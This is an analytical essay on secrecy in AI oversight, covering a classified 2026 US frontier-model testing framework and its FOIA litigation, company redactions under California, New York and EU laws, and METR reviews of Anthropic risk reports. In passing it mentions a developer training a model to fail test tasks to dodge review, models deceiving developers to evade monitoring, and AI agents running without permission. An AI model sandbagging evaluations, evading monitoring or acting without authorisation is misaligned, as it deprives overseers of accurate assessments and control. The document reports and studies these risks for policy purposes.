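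Companies have also complained about the work of renewing claims. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* lists worries about how EPA will notify companies, how companies will track their claims, and what happens when the responsible employees have left. The paperwork itself looks manageable, especially for a company that can reuse its old reasons, and in 2005 the industry told auditors that such a requirement would not be disruptive.

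The risk of accidentally losing a valuable secret is more serious. After ten years of mergers and staff changes, a warning may go to an account that nobody checks. EPA has tried to reduce that risk by sending direct notices and publishing monthly lists of the filings and companies affected. A company that misses both the notices and the lists can still lose protection for a formula it uses every day.

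## The classified US framework for testing frontier AI, 2026

The EPA publishes the rules it uses to judge companies' secrecy claims, even when the information stays secret. In 2026 the US government set up a program to test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, but kept most of the program's rules secret. Officials classified the tests and finished a framework for companies without publishing it. When a watchdog group sued for the records, officials refused to release any of them.

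### What the order classified

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order allows the government at most 30 days to review a new model before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for working with developers.

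The testing is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, roughly how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

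The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will count as covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. It can also help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early to strengthen their defenses. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may have to wait more than 30 days. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for new models.

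The word "classified" occurs only once in the order, in the phrase about benchmarking, and whether it also covers the threshold is unclear. Axios reported that it does. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that later sued, argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the order classifies only the testing method. The order does not classify the framework under either reading.

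### The testing center that stopped publishing

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had been the government's main unit for testing AI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

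There was also a rivalry inside the administration. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and the *Journal* described the order as a win for him and for the Treasury Secretary. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Both motives could have played a part, and the reporting doesn't show which mattered more.

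CAISI was in a weak position to resist. The White House had removed the center's new head in April after four days in the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had no provision for telling the public about the tests, so CAISI had been publishing by choice.

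Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In his letter, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and said he wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also argued that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

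The pause was only partial. NIST later published cyber tests that CAISI had run with Britain's AI Security Institute on Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July. It also posted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, released a week after the reported instruction. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Khanna, a California Democrat, cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered content manipulation (Khanna, 2026).

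This pattern may exist because American companies give CAISI their unreleased models in confidence, while the US government has no duty of confidentiality to Chinese developers. Fear of misuse explains it less well. A report on how well a Chinese model can hack is about as useful to a criminal as a report on an American one, and the Kimi K3 tests included American models for comparison, with their safeguards switched off.

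### A framework for those in the room

On June 12, while agencies were still writing the voluntary framework, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to stop foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30 after private negotiations. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

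On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about these events. In their letter, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they accepted that the security concerns might have been real. They asked what standards and legal powers the government was using, which officials made the decisions, and how a company could contest them. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary".

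That day the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. An unnamed official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). No official is known to have come closer to describing the framework's status. The remark strongly implies that the text was unclassified, although the speaker was anonymous and was talking loosely about "things".

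On August 4 the White House went through the framework with staff from several companies. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Other companies did not know whether they or their customers would qualify for early access to new models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was also unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

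Some of the contents leaked within hours. *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report citing people briefed on the meetings, said the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either phrase. It left out open models, which anyone can download. During the government's review, a model would stay in a high-security environment that few employees could access, with detailed logs of who did. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release.

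If this account is right, the framework is broader and vaguer than the order, which covers only cyber capabilities. People who had read the framework knew little more than those who hadn't. In September, sources told Axios for a second *Scoop* (2026) that they still didn't know how to engage the government, who would review their models, or which models counted. One said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

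### Thirty records, all withheld

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the complete text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also sought the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program. The group requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse, created under the order, where AI companies and the government work together to find and fix software flaws.

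One of the four, the Office of the National Cyber Director, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on September 1, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. It wanted the records within a month because, it said in its complaint, their value was "measured in weeks" (Protect Democracy (2026)). Congress was debating a law that GOLD EAGLE depends on, and companies were already putting new models through the review.

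In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four categories of records. The administration then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its refusal came on October 30, in a letter with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) set out the contents:

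| Records | Pages | Date (2026) | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government claimed Exemption 1, for classified information, and Exemption 3, for information that another law keeps secret. For Exemption 3, it relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects data about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and privileged advice.

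The claim that the framework is classified seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the text afterward. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only one document at a time and with a senior official's personal involvement. The letter as quoted doesn't settle the matter. It says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which falls between the "serious" damage of Secret and the "exceptionally grave" damage of Top Secret.

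The other two grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The 2015 law protects what companies tell the government, but officials wrote the framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did comment on a draft, however. Exemption 5 mostly protects advice given before a decision, and the White House had said the framework was complete. A separate privilege for the President's communications can cover finished documents, but it is harder to claim for a text officials have already discussed with companies.

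The first partner message is from June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, which may mean that the agencies found none.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the withholdings in the documents it reviewed in early November. Judges usually defer to officials on Exemption 1, but in a 2025 case a judge refused to let the Office of the Director of National Intelligence withhold several passages under Exemptions 1 and 3 because the office had offered "little more than boilerplate language" (Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025)).

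Congress has not required the White House to make its framework public. The five senators urged the administration to work with them on putting a public framework into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Those requirements would not by themselves make the White House's framework public.

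### Why some of this should be secret

The case for classifying the tests is that the NSA could not rely on the scores if the tasks were public. Suppose the benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, and a model that solves 120 of them is covered. If the government published the tasks, solutions would soon appear online and end up in the text that developers use for training. A model could then pass 120 by memorizing answers, without being able to break into anything new. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could also train its model to fail those particular tasks while keeping the underlying skill.

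Publishing the tasks would also show what the government can detect. If none of them tested, say, attacks on industrial control systems, a hostile state would learn that a model capable of such attacks might pass unnoticed. Some tasks may also include real, unfixed flaws or techniques the NSA itself uses, so publishing them would give attackers some of the instructions they need.

The results can also be dangerous. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and they restricted access to the findings.

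Disclosure could do clear harm here, because anyone who learned the methods might be able to attack systems still in use, and replacing the cryptography takes time. The companies also told the public what it most needed to know. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. On December 2, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. People outside the two companies therefore had some independent evidence for a claim they couldn't check themselves.

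Even this secrecy has drawbacks. A bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which of its systems to fix first. And if two companies got this far separately, others may follow, so withholding the methods probably helps only for a limited time. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The need for secrecy should shrink as people replace the weak algorithms, but it won't disappear, because someone may have recorded old encrypted messages to read later.

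There are also sensible reasons, mostly unrelated to attackers, to be discreet about the framework in its first few months, though they don't justify classifying any of it. The program is new and voluntary, and officials may want to change it quickly. A company might hesitate to hand over its most valuable product if every term of the arrangement were argued over in public.

### The objection to secret rules

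Critics mostly accept that the tests themselves need protection, but they object to the secrecy of the process around them. Protect Democracy argued that each review of a new model applies rules that outsiders can never examine in time to matter. Investors were committing money under those rules, and California's legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal rules.

Smaller developers don't know which models are covered, what the thresholds are or who gets early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, so they helped to shape rules that their smaller competitors can't read. The disadvantage may be modest for now, because many companies with less advanced models seem likely to fall outside the framework. But a small company whose next model might be covered has to plan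 without knowing the thresholds.

Another worry is that officials who choose early partners in secret can reward friends and punish critics. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) pointed to earlier retaliation against AI companies. Before the order, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". That shows the administration was willing to use government power against a developer, but not that anyone has chosen partners unfairly under the framework. The secrecy makes that charge hard to prove or refute.

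Under the order, a developer can decline to take part and release its model anyway, so Allen goes too far in describing the executive branch as "choosing which companies can release their products" through the framework. But after June 12, every developer knew that the government could use export controls to shut a model down with 90 minutes' notice. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. A company may reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined, which makes the published limits on a voluntary program less reassuring than they look.

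The senators thought the secrecy could also harm security, because customers who can't predict when they might lose access to an American model may switch to Chinese ones, which are cheap and easy to deploy. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. That is weak evidence that customers switched, and the shutdown itself, rather than the secrecy around it, may have caused the rise. The argument supports publishing the rules more than publishing the tests, because customers need to know when the government might cut off access, but not which hacking tasks it uses to test models.

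One of the declarations in the lawsuit quotes a writer who feared that a process built on White House discretion would "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance" (Protect Democracy (2026)).

### How well the reasons fit

No court or review panel is known to have tested the government's reasons, so the last column is a judgment about how well each item fits the reasons that officials or their defenders can offer.

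| Item | How officials withhold it | Does the reason fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Classified under the order | Yes |
| Detailed results, such as a working attack | Shared "as appropriate" | Yes, until people fix the flaw |
| Threshold | Reportedly classified | Partly |
| Names of trusted partners | Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 | Partly |
| Overall scores | Assessments shared "as appropriate"; CAISI told to pause its reports | Weakly, once a model is public |
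| Procedures | Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 | Weakly, apart from security arrangements |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Not published | No clear reason given |
| Legal authority | Exemption 5 | Only for the lawyers' advice |

Whether to keep the threshold secret is a harder question than either side admits. Drivers know the speed limit even though the police don't announce where they will measure it, and a developer that knows the passing score but not the questions would find it hard to aim just below. But "60 percent" on a secret test would mean nothing to the public. A description in words would be more useful, for example that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A small developer could then tell roughly where it stood without the government revealing any of the tasks. A foreign government would learn something about what worries the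 NSA, but probably only what it could have guessed.

The names of trusted partners need some protection because an attacker who wants a powerful unreleased model could try to steal it from a partner with poor security. The government's stated reason is that it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Both reasons are plausible, but the first matters much less once the model is on general sale. The government could protect the names and still disclose how many partners there are, what industries they come from and whether any are foreign governments.

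The Kimi K3 report is a precedent for publishing overall scores. CAISI and its British partner combined results from public and private benchmarks, using a method related to one that exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. They published the comparison and its margins of error while keeping some of the tests private. The same approach could work for an American model after its release. Before then, a company has a commercial reason to keep its results private, and a high hacking score might also attract attempts to steal the model.

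The refusal to release anything looks hardest to defend in the case of the seven-page framework. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and according to the letter, they could separate nothing. Details of how the government stores a model and logs access to it could help a thief. But according to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them. It is hard to see how publishing that statement would damage national security. The same is true of the name of the office a company should contact and the steps for disputing a decision, if the framework includes them. A leak doesn't oblige the government to confirm what a document contains, but the leaked passage gives some idea of what else may be in the framework.

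The criteria for choosing partners may not exist in writing. The index describes messages that name approved partners but no document that explains how officials chose them. If no such document exists, someone would have to write the criteria before they could be disclosed.

Legal authority is the only question on which officials did not cite national security. They answered it with a draft executive order that includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and withheld the draft as privileged. Exemption 5 is normally used to protect drafts and legal advice, and officials would get worse advice if lawyers expected it to become public. But the government can name the laws it relies on without releasing what its lawyers wrote. It may not need much legal authority for a program that companies join by choice.

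## Company redactions under AI transparency laws

The White House never published its framework for testing AI models. California requires AI developers to publish their own safety documents but lets them redact parts. The developer decides what to redact, much as a chemical company decides which parts of a filing to mark confidential. New York has copied California's rules. The European Union has a similar system, but a regulator there sees the full text.

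### What a developer may cut in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments in the transparency reports. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

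AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows a developer to make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose a developer writes that its model helped testers with nine of the twelve steps in growing a dangerous virus, and names the three steps where it failed. A terrorist could use those names to work out where to seek other help, so the developer could reasonably remove them and explain that it cut details of a biological test to protect the public. Removing the score of nine out of twelve would be harder to justify. But if the developer cut both and gave the same explanation, a reader couldn't tell that one cut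 had a much weaker justification.

Some redaction is unavoidable because the framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, and publishing a full description would help thieves.

"Necessary" is a strict standard, but the law gives nobody the job of applying it. A developer doesn't have to send the state the full text or ask anyone to approve its redactions. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. But the law has no separate penalty for redacting too much, and these fines don't apply to developers below the revenue threshold.

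The developer's employees may be the law's best check on redactions. Those who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law bars the company from retaliating against them. Such an employee could report a redaction that they knew hid an embarrassing test result rather than a trade secret.

Redactions have no expiry date. After five years the developer may delete the full text, so a redaction that made sense for a few months could become permanent.

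### Incident reports the public can't request

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term includes a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), doesn't apply to these documents or to employees' reports.

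California's constitution requires lawmakers to explain why they are limiting public access to records. In SB 53, their reason was that releasing these documents could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a good reason for secrecy in the first weeks. If someone has stolen a model through a security flaw, publishing the report could show other attackers how to do the same before the company fixes the flaw. Companies may also report more frankly if they know their competitors won't read the result. But the exemption covers the whole report and never expires, even after the company has fixed the flaw.

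The public is supposed to learn about incidents from summaries. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If only two or three incidents happen in a year, the summary may have to be very vague to conceal which companies were involved.

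### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The wording of the redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost identical to California's. New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, but the state's first annual summary isn't due until January 2028.

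New York differs mainly in creating an office to run its law, which California has not done. The office will be inside the Department of Financial Services, and the state will charge large developers for its cost. It can write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including making developers send it their frameworks. If it asked for the unredacted versions, its officials could compare them with the published ones.

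Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires regulators to keep companies' trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for the data they need and delete it when they no longer need it. The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows companies to redact what they make public. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and their reports on the riskiest models, generally unredacted. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

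| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks redactions | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | Nobody routinely; the new office could start | The AI Office has the full text to compare, for companies that signed |
| Do they expire? | No | No | No |
| Penalty for overclaiming | None specifically; up to $1 million for a document that breaks the law | None specifically; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None specifically; general fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

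The European arrangement gives the regulator more information than California's does but guarantees the public less. A company that signs the code can publish a short summary without explaining each cut, whereas California requires it to tell readers that something is missing and give some idea why.

### What Anthropic cut, and what a reviewer thought

The best evidence on how developers use redactions comes from reports that no law required. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy and addresses SB 53 in separate documents, according to a footnote in its February *Risk Report* (2026). The risk reports are useful here because Anthropic let METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models and studies the risks they pose, read some of them in full.

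The first of these reports, in 2025, assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the organizations using them. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted some text because it would have increased the risk of misuse, and other text because it would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. An internal review team and METR saw the unredacted report, and Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

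METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four tests:

- what kind of information the company had cut, and how much
- whether the stated reasons were right
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic trained its models and filtered the training data, how the models differed from earlier ones, and the state of its internal research. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. Without that confirmation, a reader couldn't know whether Anthropic had also changed the text around the redactions.

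Only two of the redacted subjects mattered to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The other was how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both helped show that the newer models hadn't suddenly become much more capable. METR agreed that the details should stay secret but asked Anthropic to summarize them. Readers of the final report learned that METR had received this information, though they couldn't check the estimate themselves.

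METR found more to criticize in the 2026 report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought the fifth should have been labeled "public safety and operational security", and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. Still, it judged that disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk. METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

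The mistaken label would matter more in a document governed by SB 53. The law allows redactions for trade secrets but doesn't mention commercial sensitivity, which is much broader. A company might want to hide a delayed project or an unflattering comparison with a rival to protect sales, but neither is necessarily a trade secret. If developers apply the looser standard from their voluntary reports to the documents the law requires, some of their redactions will probably be unlawful, and people outside the companies are unlikely to notice.

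Anthropic sometimes told readers very little about what it had removed. The table of contents of the February 2026 risk report lists one section only as "[Appendix redacted]", without giving its subject.

The most serious complaint concerns the next risk report, published in August 2026. Anthropic had given its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model's review criticized Anthropic for redacting the whole account of one incident, which it rated among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned. According to the review, Anthropic could have described the incident in general terms, and "the public record is poorer for its absence".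 Anthropic published the review and called its criticisms fair.

The reviewer was Anthropic's own product, so it was not independent, and it spent only 24 minutes on the review. But it had very broad access, and a bias in Anthropic's favor would have made it less likely to object. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the details of the incident. It is harder to see why it couldn't publish a general description, given that it accepted the criticism.

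The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not asked for one when the August report came out. METR later reviewed that report's sections on misalignment and automated research, publishing its assessments in October and November (METR's *Updates* (2026)).

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

For other developers, the evidence comes mainly from cuts to METR's reports about them. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later listed some of what had come out:

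- details of a checklist that METR used to confirm its assumptions with the company
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI

He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Even so, the reasoning extracts could have helped other researchers judge the model for themselves.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

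The companies had no right to approve METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an improvement on earlier agreements, but they could redact or anonymize any confidential information about themselves. The report states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to those conclusions, and acknowledged that companies had removed other interesting details without any note to readers.

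Any of the four companies could also have withdrawn without METR telling anyone. METR said that its dependence on good relations with the companies made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid enough to defend nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from the report which one withheld the most.

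These concessions probably gave METR much more access. Without them, it might have seen no internal models at all, and the public would have learned less. But a reviewer that needs a company's permission to come back has less power than a regulator, which can demand the documents.

### Is there evidence of overclaiming?

There is a little evidence of over-redaction, all of it from Anthropic. In the Opus 4.6 report, two of the five redactions had inaccurate or incomplete labels, and Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage. In the August report, it withheld an entire incident that it could apparently have described in outline. Neither example shows Anthropic inventing a security reason to hide misconduct, and METR found the redactions in the two reports it read in full reasonable overall.

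That is too small a sample to estimate a rate, and it probably makes the industry's redactions look more careful than they are. Anthropic chose to invite a reviewer and knew METR would comment on its cuts, so it had more reason to be careful than a developer whose redactions nobody else will read. The examples come from Anthropic more because it was open to review than because its redactions are better or worse than those of other companies.

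A fair test would use a random sample of redactions from documents that several companies published under SB 53. Reviewers who don't depend on those companies for access would read the full text and judge whether each redaction was necessary on one of the law's grounds, and whether the published description of it was as informative as it could safely be. Developers have to keep the full text for five years, so someone with the authority to request it could still run this test on the first documents published under the law.

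### Writing less instead

A developer can also avoid redactions by never writing the sensitive passage. The duty to describe and justify redactions applies only to text removed from a document, so a developer that writes one vague sentence about a test instead of a page of results has nothing to explain. SB 53 may even encourage this, because readers are more likely to notice a redaction than an omission.

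The law sets some limits on what developers can hide. The framework must cover ten topics, from how a developer defines dangerous capabilities to how it responds to incidents. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the transparency reports need only "summaries" of risk assessments and their results, and the law sets no minimum level of detail for these. New York sets a slightly higher standard by requiring the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail".

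METR's reviews show how much a report can leave out without any visible redactions. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions. One answer concerned a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The report had said the model performed significantly better than earlier models, but Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made the model look somewhat less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers learned of the problems only because METR mentioned them in its review.

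The February 2026 risk report is a clearer example. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model met the company's threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had no redactions to assess in that section. But Anthropic had shared the survey questions privately, and METR found that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". An employee who thought there was a 40 percent chance would have counted as evidence that the risk was low.

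Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere that five employees at first gave higher answers. The company then contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the claim about all 16 was inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any sign of such automation. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to veto the review's publication, but it did not do so and removed nothing from the text.

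Anthropic's 186-page August report shows that a developer will sometimes disclose an embarrassing failure. The company reported that for eleven months its filters against helping people make biological weapons had not worked on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had used those platforms, for some 133 million exchanges. The February report had not considered the platforms, and Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. Checking the February redactions would not have exposed the gap, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it yet, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

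The blogger thezvi had been skeptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he was won over by how much Anthropic revealed without being required to. He still thought the August report was good news only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

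## What the cases share and whether AI oversight will repeat them

A diplomat marking a cable about a wedding, a chemical company filling in a form and an AI developer editing a safety report could each suffer if the wrong detail got out, but would suffer little for keeping a harmless one secret. That imbalance is the most likely common cause of the needless secrecy in all these systems, and it exists in AI oversight too. But it isn't the only cause, and AI differs from the older cases in some important ways.

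### What secrecy costs the person who chooses it

A simple incentive model describes the choice. Someone marks information secret when

*p × B > m*

Here *p* is the chance that releasing the information will get that person into trouble, *B* is how much the trouble would harm them, and *m* is the effort of marking it secret, usually a few seconds' work. The formula leaves out the harm secrecy does to everyone else. Harm to the country from releasing the information matters only so far as it makes trouble for that person more likely.

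The numbers in this example are invented. An official has written a memo about a weapons supplier's late deliveries. She thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing it would get her into trouble, which would be as bad for her as losing 2,000 hours, about a year's work. Her expected loss from releasing the memo is therefore two hours. Marking it Secret takes one minute, so she marks it. She would do the same unless she thought the chance of trouble was below 1 in 120,000.

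The public faces different costs. Suppose releasing the memo has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping an adversary do $1 million of damage, for an expected cost of $100. Keeping it secret costs other people $50 a year in storage, vetting and work done without the information, or $500 over ten years. Secrecy therefore leaves the public $400 worse off than release would, even though it suits the official.

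Reforms can change her side of the comparison. Suppose she has to write a reason for each marking, which takes ten minutes. Suppose also that auditors check 1 marking in 50, and that each needless one they find takes her 40 hours of retraining and argument. That adds an average of 48 minutes per needless marking. Finally, suppose a rule protecting people who release information in good faith cuts her chance of trouble to a quarter.

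| Rules in force | Cost to her of marking | Expected cost to her of releasing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these reforms | 1 minute | 120 minutes | Marks |
| Written reason | 11 minutes | 120 minutes | Marks |
| Written reason and audits | 59 minutes | 120 minutes | Marks |
| Written reason and protection | 11 minutes | 30 minutes | Marks |
| All three | 59 minutes | 30 minutes | Releases |

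With these numbers, no single reform changes her mind, but audits and protection together would, even without the written reason. Writing the reason is a minor chore, and it is useful mainly because it gives the auditor something to check. It may also make her notice that she can't think of any damage.

If the memo named an informant, the chance of trouble might be 1 in 20, and she would mark it under any of these rules. That assumes the auditors can tell a real secret from a needless one. If they can't, the audits will also discourage people from protecting real secrets.

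An expiry date doesn't affect her choice on the first day, but it limits the damage. Forty years of secrecy would cost the public $2,000, while ten would cost $500. If the secret then lapses by itself, there is nobody obvious to blame for releasing it. That advantage disappears when an official has to approve the release first, as happened with "automatic" declassification. The reviewer then faces much the same comparison as the person who marked the memo.

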